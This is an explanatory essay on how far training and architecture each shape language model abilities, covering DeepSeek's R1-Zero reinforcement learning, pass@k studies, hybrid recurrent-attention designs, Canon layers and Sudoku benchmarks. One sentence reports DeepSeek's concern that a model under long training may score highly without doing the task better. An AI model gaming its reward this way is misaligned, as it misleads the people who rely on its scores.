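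| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | Same configuration | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 137.2 | 134.7–142.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | Same configuration | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Same design, larger | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.6 | 142.4–152.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Sparse attention added | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |

The scores of the four models with the same configuration span nine points, slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on this index. Each score is uncertain by several points, but the uncertainty ranges for the original V3 and the updated R1 do not overlap. Part of R1's lead comes from the long chain of thought it writes before answering, which gives it more computation per question. The updated V3 is not a reasoning model of this kind, yet it scored four points higher than the original V3.

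Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B changed by a similar amount. The April and July 2025 versions have the same number of weights and the same estimated training compute, but scored 139.7 and 145.8.

Comparisons between companies are harder to interpret. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored within a point of each other, although Kimi has about 50% more weights. The two models differ in attention, training text and post-training, so the near tie does not show that size made no difference. Mistral trained its own weights on its own data, so comparing Mistral Large 3 with V3 would not isolate the effect of the larger experts.

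### From DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero

DeepSeek-V3-Base is V3 after pretraining only. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, skipping the usual training on instructions. The two models therefore have the same configuration and differ by a single stage of training.

DeepSeek used problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. It prompted the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. The program scored each response by two equally weighted rules. The first rewarded a correct final answer, which for a programming problem meant passing a set of tests. The second rewarded placing the reasoning between the right markers. Neither rule measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek chose not to score responses with a neural network because, in long training runs, a model may find ways to score highly without doing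 the task better.

Each of the 10,400 training steps worked roughly like this:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions.
2. The program gives each response a reward, r.
3. The algorithm compares each response with the other responses to the same question and calculates its advantage, A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation).
4. It adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, within limits that stop the model from changing too much at once.

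Ignoring the reward for format, suppose that four of the 16 responses are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on the model already answering correctly some of the time.

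DeepSeek tracked progress on AIME 2024, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from about 5 problems to about 23. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The 77.9% is from the later version of the paper, published in *Nature*. The first preprint, from January 2025, gave 71.0%.

The model's responses also grew much longer during training, often to thousands of tokens, and it checked its work and changed its approach more often. At one point, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more when reconsidering a step. After 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. Some of the improvement therefore came from doing more computation per problem, but V3-Base could also have written long answers, and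 training made it use the extra tokens productively.

Pretraining, as well as reinforcement learning, contributed to this behaviour. V3-Base was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a lot of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the paper, this training allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

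To make R1 itself, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base and alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning. The table gives scores for AIME and for AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to ordinary requests.

| Weights | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
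| R1 Dev1 | A few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Examples of reasoning and other tasks | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero and R1 are almost equally good at competition mathematics, but R1-Zero often mixed English with Chinese and its text was hard to read. The configuration was the same in all five cases. Someone who had seen only R1-Zero's AlpacaEval score might have concluded that the design was poor at helping with ordinary requests.

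### Counting a success in many attempts

Did reinforcement learning add a capability to V3-Base, or did it elicit one that was already there? Researchers often approach this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@256 of 92%. In practice nobody knows p, so researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one of them:

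pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one of four attempts is correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

One model can solve more problems than another when both get few attempts at each problem (small k), but fewer when both get many (large k). For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it might solve one 80% of the time and never solve the other.

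| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is clearly the better choice for someone who wants one answer. But if pass@k at large k measures the range of problems a model can solve at all, training has halved that range.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested models from the Qwen and Llama families before and after reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The starting models were base models for mathematics and instruction-trained models for programming and images. The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher at small k, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them at tens or hundreds of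 attempts. In one experiment, the team trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in their base models.

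AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random 1,024 times would find the right one about 64% of the time. To account for this, the team removed the questions that a model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and the curves still crossed. They also read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the six hardest problems that the base model had solved and that they could judge clearly, five had at least one correct chain of thought. The result was similar on programming tests, which are hard to pass by luck.

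They also examined distillation, in which a model trains on text written by a stronger model. One of DeepSeek's distilled models has the same configuration as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model in the study, and was trained on reasoning written by R1. It beat the base model at every k they tried. Different training of the same network therefore overcame the limit seen in the other trained models, so their architecture did not cause that limit.

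### Gains hidden by losses

ProRL, Nvidia's procedure for much longer reinforcement learning, became the main counterexample. Its developers reported that a small model trained this way solved problems that its starting model could not. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, retested the released models in *The Invisible Leash?*. They compared results question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts at some tasks. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve.

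The gains in reliability were much larger. On a difficult graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28% with one attempt and 30% with 1,024, while the starting model rose from 4% to 40%. On three other tasks, the ProRL model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts. Overall, there was more contraction than expansion, and the expansion was mostly outside mathematics.

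*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fall in pass@256 does not show that a model learned nothing new. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of them succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or 1 to 14 decimal places. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on a few favoured approaches and make it worse at problems that need others.

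Their measurements fit this account. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it no longer solved a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues updated the weights only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. On such problems, training can only make the sampled wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for other answers.

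Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* by dividing the training problems by difficulty. They trained separate copies of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and measured pass@128.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
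| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

The gains from hard problems are so small that chance could explain them. Stronger evidence comes from problems the starting model had never solved. Pass@128 on these rose steadily during training on hard problems, but not during training on all the problems. However, the model trained on hard problems also gradually forgot how to solve easy ones, and its overall pass@128 eventually fell. Nguyen and colleagues think this explains much of the disagreement. On mathematics tests, where the starting model already does well, forgetting outweighs the new solutions, while on unfamiliar puzzles there is little to forget. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already suits the task.

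A model can appear to solve new problems after training just by chance. If it solves a problem on average once in 500 attempts, it has a 77% chance of failing 128 times in a row. It would then have a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 128 attempts, even without training. A fair test would therefore also count how many problems the starting model gains and loses between two sets of its own attempts. Chance explains the steady rise during training less easily than it explains a single comparison.

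Studies also disagree about the effect of longer training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that reinforcement learning first narrows the range of solutions, then widens it if training continues. Nguyen and colleagues saw the opposite when they extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models, but a teacher guided the models on problems near their limit. Some of the new ability may therefore come from the teacher, as in distillation.

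### Why the starting weights matter

The same reinforcement learning can work much better on one model than on another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

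Both are small transformers, but their configurations differ. Gandhi and colleagues examined what the models wrote and found that, before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches fairly often, while Llama rarely did. They then briefly trained Llama on examples in which another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used these habits to work through Countdown puzzles. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen, which suggests that its design had not been holding it back.

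Llama improved just as much after training on only incorrect solutions, as long as they showed the same habits. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text left its score at roughly 30% to 35%. Further pretraining on web pages about mathematics, selected and rewritten to bring out these habits, also let Llama catch up. Its architecture was the same throughout, and testing only the original Llama would have greatly underestimated how well that network could learn the game.

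This partly supports both sides. Reinforcement learning amplified habits that were already in the weights, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But a model that had the right habits and almost never succeeded at Countdown became fairly good at it, so the training did more than bring out answers the model could already give reliably.

### New combinations of familiar skills

A base model may have every skill that a solution needs without ever combining them. For example, if it has learned separately to reverse a word and to repeat a word's last letter, doing one after the other would be new in a modest sense. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes such an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained models on functions f and g but withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned to combine the functions through reinforcement learning, and they carried the skill over to new settings.

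*Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts with this. In its experiment, reinforcement learning extended the skill of combining steps but did not create it. The models learned individual calculations and then practised, by reinforcement learning, on chains of three to five of them. They improved a great deal if their earlier training had included some chains of two, but without such examples they did not improve at all, even though they could do each calculation separately.

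*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the earlier training covered. It compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, using up to 512 attempts per problem. The model that had learned the component skills kept its lead from reinforcement learning even with many attempts. When the model had instead memorised the combined task, the version without reinforcement learning caught up after 32 attempts.

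Results on mathematics and puzzles are just as mixed. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed at problems that needed both. They also stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found more transfer in Countdown puzzles. They drew each solution as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and an operation at each fork. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, using tree shapes they had not seen. The models had more trouble with lopsided trees than with balanced ones, a difference that an average pass@k score would not reveal.

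Studies of the networks' internal activity also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features linked to reasoning that were not noticeably active early in reinforcement learning but were by the end, and interprets them as new behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which answers models gave but had little effect on their internal representations of arithmetic errors. The studies measured different things, and a network might well gain a few features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

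### What counts as adding a capability

The dispute depends partly on how rare a success can be and still count. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every token some probability above zero, so any model can produce any text of finite length. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular 1,000-token proof about once in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ attempts, but nobody would say that it could prove the theorem. Pass@k is informative only because researchers stop at a few hundred or a few thousand attempts, and a different limit can change which model scores higher.

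If a capability is something a model does reliably, V3-Base lacked the capability that R1-Zero has, because it failed most AIME problems on most attempts. The answer is less clear under Harding and Sharadin's suggestion that a model already had an ability if very little training brings it out. Epoch AI's estimates imply that all of R1's additional training took roughly 6% as many operations as V3's training. That is a small share, but it is about 2 × 10²³ operations, around two-thirds of the number used to train GPT-3.

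Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence that reinforcement learning moves a network only a short way from its starting weights. They predicted the outputs of trained models by extending a straight line from those weights. The predictions were nearly exact for four models trained with reinforcement learning, but far off for two models trained on examples. The two groups also differed in their training data and, in most cases, their starting models, so the comparison was not controlled.

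V3-Base's low AIME score did not show the limit of what its configuration could do. Either the model already had an ability that the score did not reflect, and reinforcement learning elicited it, or reinforcement learning added the ability by changing only the weights.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematics library, certified the proof as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*,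 2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, confirmed it with his own computer checks (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Claude could not have copied the proof from its training text, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. This is a serious problem for the claim that language models can never reason because they learn only which words tend to follow which. A critic can still say that Claude does not reason, if reasoning requires some kind of understanding or experience. But a model evidently does not need that kind of reasoning to help prove one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, so knowing that language models lack it would not help anyone predict which intellectual tasks they will fail at.

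The result is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge guided the approach, although he says in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It also comes from a field where failed attempts matter unusually little, because a proof checker can reject any number of wrong arguments. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts may be as useful there as one that succeeds every time, apart from the cost, so pass@1,000 is a practical measure of ability. It would mean much less in medicine or law, where no program can reliably pick out the right answer.

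The proof is also limited as evidence about transformers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the full architectures of their leading models, which may contain components that a plain transformer lacks. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how closely Claude's design resembles GPT-2's, or which differences mattered. DeepSeek's results are much less impressive, but its configuration is public, so anyone can confirm that V3-Base and R1-Zero differ only in their weights.

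## Changing the architecture while training stays the same

Researchers can also reverse DeepSeek's experiment by keeping the training the same and changing the architecture. Such comparisons show that training alone doesn't determine a model's abilities. Networks of different designs trained on the same text learn to predict ordinary words in much the same way, but on some tasks a small change in design has a large effect.

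### Three designs, one text

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models from scratch. Mamba and RWKV are modern recurrent designs with a fixed-size memory, like the LSTM. The models had 130 to 169 million weights and were trained on about 2 billion tokens of web text. For each of six seeds, the researchers trained one model of each design on the same text in the same order.

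The researchers saved every model 73 times during training and recorded the probabilities it gave to tens of thousands of words in new sentences. They compared these probabilities with simple rules. One rule uses only how common a word is. An n-gram rule also uses the words just before it, so a 5-gram rule predicts a word from how often it followed the previous four in the training text. Another rule measures how close a word's meaning is to that of its context.

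All three designs went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to resemble plain word frequencies, then 2-gram rules, then longer ones. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between different designs. Pythia transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights followed the same order. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main influence on these phases.

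This is good evidence about ordinary word prediction, but weaker evidence about capability. The Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained only briefly. Early in training, the simple rules explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. They explained much less in the largest Pythia models late in training, when those models' lead on standard tests was also growing. Two models could also agree on almost every ordinary word and still differ completely on a rare skill.

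In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, their internal representations become more alike, whatever their architecture. This should happen even if one network learns from images and another from text, because both kinds of data come from the same world. They compared which items different networks treat as similar, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models.

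Critics reply that the agreement is far from complete and depends on how researchers measure it. For example, two networks must make the same finer distinctions to count as a match when there are more items to choose from. Gröger and colleagues also found some agreement between untrained models from different families, which cannot come from learning about the world. Even if the hypothesis is correct, two networks could both represent two chess positions as similar while only one network can find the winning move.

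### A task that needs two kinds of layer

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that neither transformers nor recurrent networks should be able to solve, but that a mixture of the two should. In the task, a short program stores a list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list. It then swaps the variables many times and looks up one bit.

For example, suppose the bits are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, with positions counted from 0. Variable *a* holds 2, *b* holds 4 and *c* holds 0. After the program swaps *a* with *b* and then *a* with *c*, *a* holds 0, so the bit at position *a* is 1. To answer correctly, a network has to track the swaps and then look up the bit at the resulting position.

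If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as conjectured, a transformer of fixed depth cannot track arbitrarily long sequences of swaps in one pass. A recurrent network can track them, but its fixed-size memory cannot hold an arbitrarily long list. A hybrid can track the swaps with recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. It can also look up the five bits first and then swap them.

The recurrent layers are of a type called Gated DeltaNet. Each head keeps a table of numbers, S, as its memory. It computes a query q, a key k and a value v for each token, as attention does, and then updates the table:

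S_new = α · S_old · (I − 2β · kkᵀ) + vkᵀ,  output = S_new · q

I is the identity matrix, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the token. A low α makes the memory fade. To see how the layer performs a swap, take α and β as practically 1, v as zero, and k as (1, −1)/√2. The matrix in brackets is then

| | |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 |

which exchanges two columns of the memory. Without the factor of 2, all four entries would be ½. Both columns would then become their average, and the memory would lose track of which was which.

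Merrill and colleagues trained small networks of each type on the combined task and on its two parts.

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swaps | Falls quickly as swaps increase | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Looking up a bit | Nearly perfect | 68% with 128 bits | Perfect |
| Both together | Gets worse with length | Gets worse with length | Essentially perfect |

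Removing the factor of 2, a single constant in the architecture, cut the hybrid's accuracy on the combined task with 128 swaps from near-perfect to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The networks in this experiment had to answer at once, and a chain of thought would lift that limit on a transformer.

### The same change in a model with 7 billion weights

A network may do better on such a task without being a better language model. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained a hybrid version of Olmo 3 7B, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, on up to 6 trillion tokens. They replaced three quarters of its attention layers, those in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of earlier text, with recurrent layers.

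The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. The table compares the two models' scores after pretraining and after mid-training.

| Test | Transformer, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Transformer, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
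| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |

The hybrid was ahead on most of these tests, but mid-training, the extra stage of training, often mattered more than the design. It raised both models' mathematics scores by more than 34 points, while the hybrid's final lead was 1.4 points. After pretraining, the hybrid did worse than the transformer on code, although the proof concerns a task that resembles running code. The hybrid's advantage was clearer on long documents. On a test with 64,000 tokens, it scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 when the team prepared both for long inputs in the same way. With another method, the hybrid scored 85.0.

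The two models differ in more than architecture. The hybrid has 7.0 billion weights and the transformer has 6.8 billion, and the hybrid's mid-training followed the recipe of a larger Olmo model in several respects. For a stricter comparison, the team trained networks with roughly 60 million to 1 billion weights on identical text with identical settings. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the losses, with an exponent of 0.22 for every design.

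Only the data coefficient, B, clearly differed, at 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The data term is B/D^0.22, where D is the amount of training text, so the hybrid's 12% lower B reduces the term as much as training on about 1.8 times the text would. Merrill and colleagues project that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion weights and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, though the projection for 70 billion goes far beyond their experiments.

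They suggest that this happens because text contains many separate skills, and a design that can express more of them learns more from each token. This is still a hypothesis. The main measured benefit of the hybrid design is that it needs less text to learn.

### Passing information between neighbouring tokens

A much smaller addition can also speed up learning. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between tokens, even from one token to the next. Allen-Zhu added what he calls Canon layers, which mix the lists of numbers for the last few tokens into the list for the current one, hₜ:

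h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀hₜ + w₁hₜ₋₁ + w₂hₜ₋₂ + w₃hₜ₋₃

Each w is a list of learned numbers that multiplies the corresponding h entry by entry. In a network the size of the smallest GPT-2, these layers add less than 0.5% to the number of weights.

One of Allen-Zhu's tests measures how many steps a network can follow without writing them down. The network is given a shuffled list of arrows, such as A→F, C→B and F→C, and must find where a given number of steps leads from a starting point. Here, three steps from A lead to B. The real lists contained up to several hundred arrows. Allen-Zhu trained transformers on questions with up to eight steps. The ordinary transformer scored close to zero even on four steps, while the one with Canon layers scored above 50% on eight.

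Every network received the same limited amount of training, so Allen-Zhu treats the scores as a measure of how fast a design learns a skill, not of what it could eventually learn. He warns against concluding from them that an ordinary transformer cannot follow four arrows.

Canon layers also changed the ranking of the designs. Mamba2, a later version of Mamba, initially did better than a simpler design called gated linear attention. But Mamba2 already contains a component that works much like a Canon layer. When Allen-Zhu removed that component, Mamba2 fell to the level of gated linear attention. When he added Canon layers to gated linear attention, it overtook Mamba2. A difference between two families of architecture may therefore come from a small part that either could include.

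Some differences remained when Allen-Zhu gave every design Canon layers. The recurrent networks could store about 40% more knowledge, while transformers could follow two to four times as many steps. The recurrent networks had more than enough memory, so he attributes their difficulty to errors that build up as they compress and retrieve information.

### Sudoku-Extreme

A collection of hard Sudoku puzzles has become a popular example of what transformers supposedly cannot do. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the collection together with HRM, a network with only 27 million weights. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026), HRM solved 55% of the puzzles, while o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 solved none.

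TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* attributes the zeros to the transformer architecture. According to the article, transformers cannot keep several possible solutions open at once, and reasoning under constraints is "precisely what the transformer architecture cannot do". The writer is the chief executive of Pathway, which promotes its own alternative to the transformer. That does not make the argument wrong, but the comparison behind it changes the training as well as the architecture.

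HRM started from random weights and trained only on Sudoku, using 1,000 puzzles as difficult as those in the test, along with altered copies of them. Wang and colleagues used the full training set of about 3.8 million puzzles to get close to a perfect score. The language models had only their general training. Davis, Haller and colleagues later tested newer language models and several small networks on the same puzzle collection in *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026).

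| Model | Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini-high, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | General | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | General | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (October 2026) | General | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (October 2026) | General | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | General | 68% |
| HRM, 27 million weights | 1,000 puzzles and altered copies | 55% |
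| Tiny Recursive Model, 5 million weights | 1,000 puzzles and altered copies | 79.5% |
| Lattice Deduction Transformer, 0.8 million weights | 1,000 puzzles and altered copies | 99.99% |

The language models' scores rose from zero to between 44% and 68% in six months. Davis and colleagues used 200 puzzles in April and only 50 in October, but an increase this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Part of it may come from how much the models could write. In October they could use up to 100,000 tokens per puzzle and averaged between about 19,000 and 51,000, though Claude Opus 5.5 reached the limit on 14 of its 50 puzzles. Davis and colleagues report no limit for April, and the Claude 3.7 result from 2025 comes from a version limited to about 8,000 tokens.

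The October models' scores show that the earlier zeros were a poor predictor of how the next language models would perform. They do not prove that a plain transformer can solve these puzzles, because the models' full designs are secret.

The small networks that do so well are also built from transformer layers. The main difference is that they run the same layers over the puzzle repeatedly before they answer. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with four other networks trained on the same Sudoku data, with broadly matched settings and numbers of weights. A transformer that made only one pass got more than 30 cells wrong in a typical puzzle. One that repeated its eight layers 16 times solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. Repetition therefore helped on Sudoku, while HRM's special feature, a brain-inspired division into a fast module and a slow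 one, brought no clear benefit.

Davis and colleagues also found that cutting the number of repetitions in their own network from 16 to one reduced its accuracy from 99.9% to 48%. Four times as much training did not make up for the loss. A chain of thought also lets an ordinary transformer use its layers repeatedly, but the model has to pass its intermediate results through written tokens.

In another experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 1,000 times as many weights as their network, on 1,000 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. It had to write the 81 digits of the solution without reasoning first. When they trained and tested it on grids with only two empty cells, it was right 98% of the time, and with 16 empty cells, 56% of the time. It solved none of 256 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Their own network, trained on 1,000 puzzles without altered copies, solved 96.5%.

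This shows that training on the same number of puzzles is not enough to make a language model good at hard Sudoku. However, the two systems also use different solving procedures. Davis and colleagues' network keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell, removes some of them, guesses when it gets stuck, and restarts if it reaches a contradiction. It also uses rotated and relabelled versions of the puzzle while solving. When those versions were left out of both training and testing, it solved only 31.6% of the puzzles. Much of its success therefore depends on the search around the network as well as the network's design.

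The specialised networks are far cheaper for this one purpose. Davis and colleagues' network trained in 13 minutes on a single chip, while GPT-6 Astra cost $1.42 per puzzle. But they can be brittle even at Sudoku. Ren and Liu found that HRM, which had trained on hard puzzles, sometimes failed on a puzzle with only one empty cell.

### How much past progress came from architecture

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the move from LSTMs to transformers contributed to progress in language models. It expresses the gain as a saving in computation, so a new design that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10.

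They trained LSTMs and transformers with fewer than 30 million weights and found that the transformer's gain grew with scale. At a fairly high loss, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at a lower loss it was 29 times as efficient. The reason is that the transformer's loss fell more steeply as the researchers added computation. Suppose that, above the loss that no model can remove, the two designs follow

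transformer: loss = a/Cᵖ  LSTM: loss = b/C^q

where C is the amount of computation and p is larger than q. A transformer can then match an LSTM that used computation C while using less by a factor of

(b/a)^(1/p) · C^(1 − q/p)

Because p is larger than q, this factor rises with C. If q were three quarters of p, for example, every tenfold increase in computation would multiply the factor by about 1.8. A single figure for how much better transformers are than LSTMs would therefore be misleading.

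Extending the measured trends to the computing power of a typical notable model in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| Better balance between size and amount of text, as in Chinchilla | 3.7 times |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Combined | About 3,360 times |

The gains multiply, so the researchers compare their logarithms. On that scale, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the total gain. Later changes to the transformer mattered much less. As they grew, a modern transformer and one with 2017 components improved at almost the same rate, and most individual changes gave a less than twofold gain. This fits Raschka's view that GPT and the newer families are similar in architecture.

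These figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated from tiny networks to models that used vastly more computation. A small error in either exponent would greatly change the estimate of 352. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years learning how to scale them. The study leaves out better training text and reinforcement learning, and its total is below an earlier estimate of 22,000 for progress between 2012 and 2023.

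Patel and Han, by contrast, found that newer text brought a larger gain than newer recipes. But they compared recipes from 2019 onwards, after transformers had replaced LSTMs, so their result does not contradict this one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new design could do worse than existing ones in small networks but better in large ones.

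## The comparison with human development

People who reject the argument from architecture often point to the human brain. A newborn cannot speak but may be writing novels thirty years later. Of two adults from the same village, one may read fluently while the other never learned to read. In each case, the brains have the same general design but very different abilities, so a shared design does not imply shared abilities.

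This is a fair reply to the argument on its own, though comparing GPT-3 with an untrained copy would show the same thing without any biology. People usually take the analogy further and suggest that if training does for a transformer what growing up does for a child, a model's failures may only mean that it is at an early stage. Whether this is right depends on how much of human ability comes from experience, and on whether models acquire their abilities in a similar way.

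### Two uses of the analogy

In 2020 the pseudonymous writer orthonormal published *Developmental Stages of GPTs*, a post whose title presents successive models as stages in a single course of growth. According to a later forum post, *10/50/90% chance of GPT-N Transformative AI?*, it suggested that there might be "zero more cognitive breakthroughs" between the GPT models of the time and an AI with an impact the size of the Industrial Revolution, and that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough. But parents know that a two-year-old will soon speak in full sentences because earlier children did. No model had reached the later stages in 2020, so nobody could use the comparison to predict which abilities would come next.

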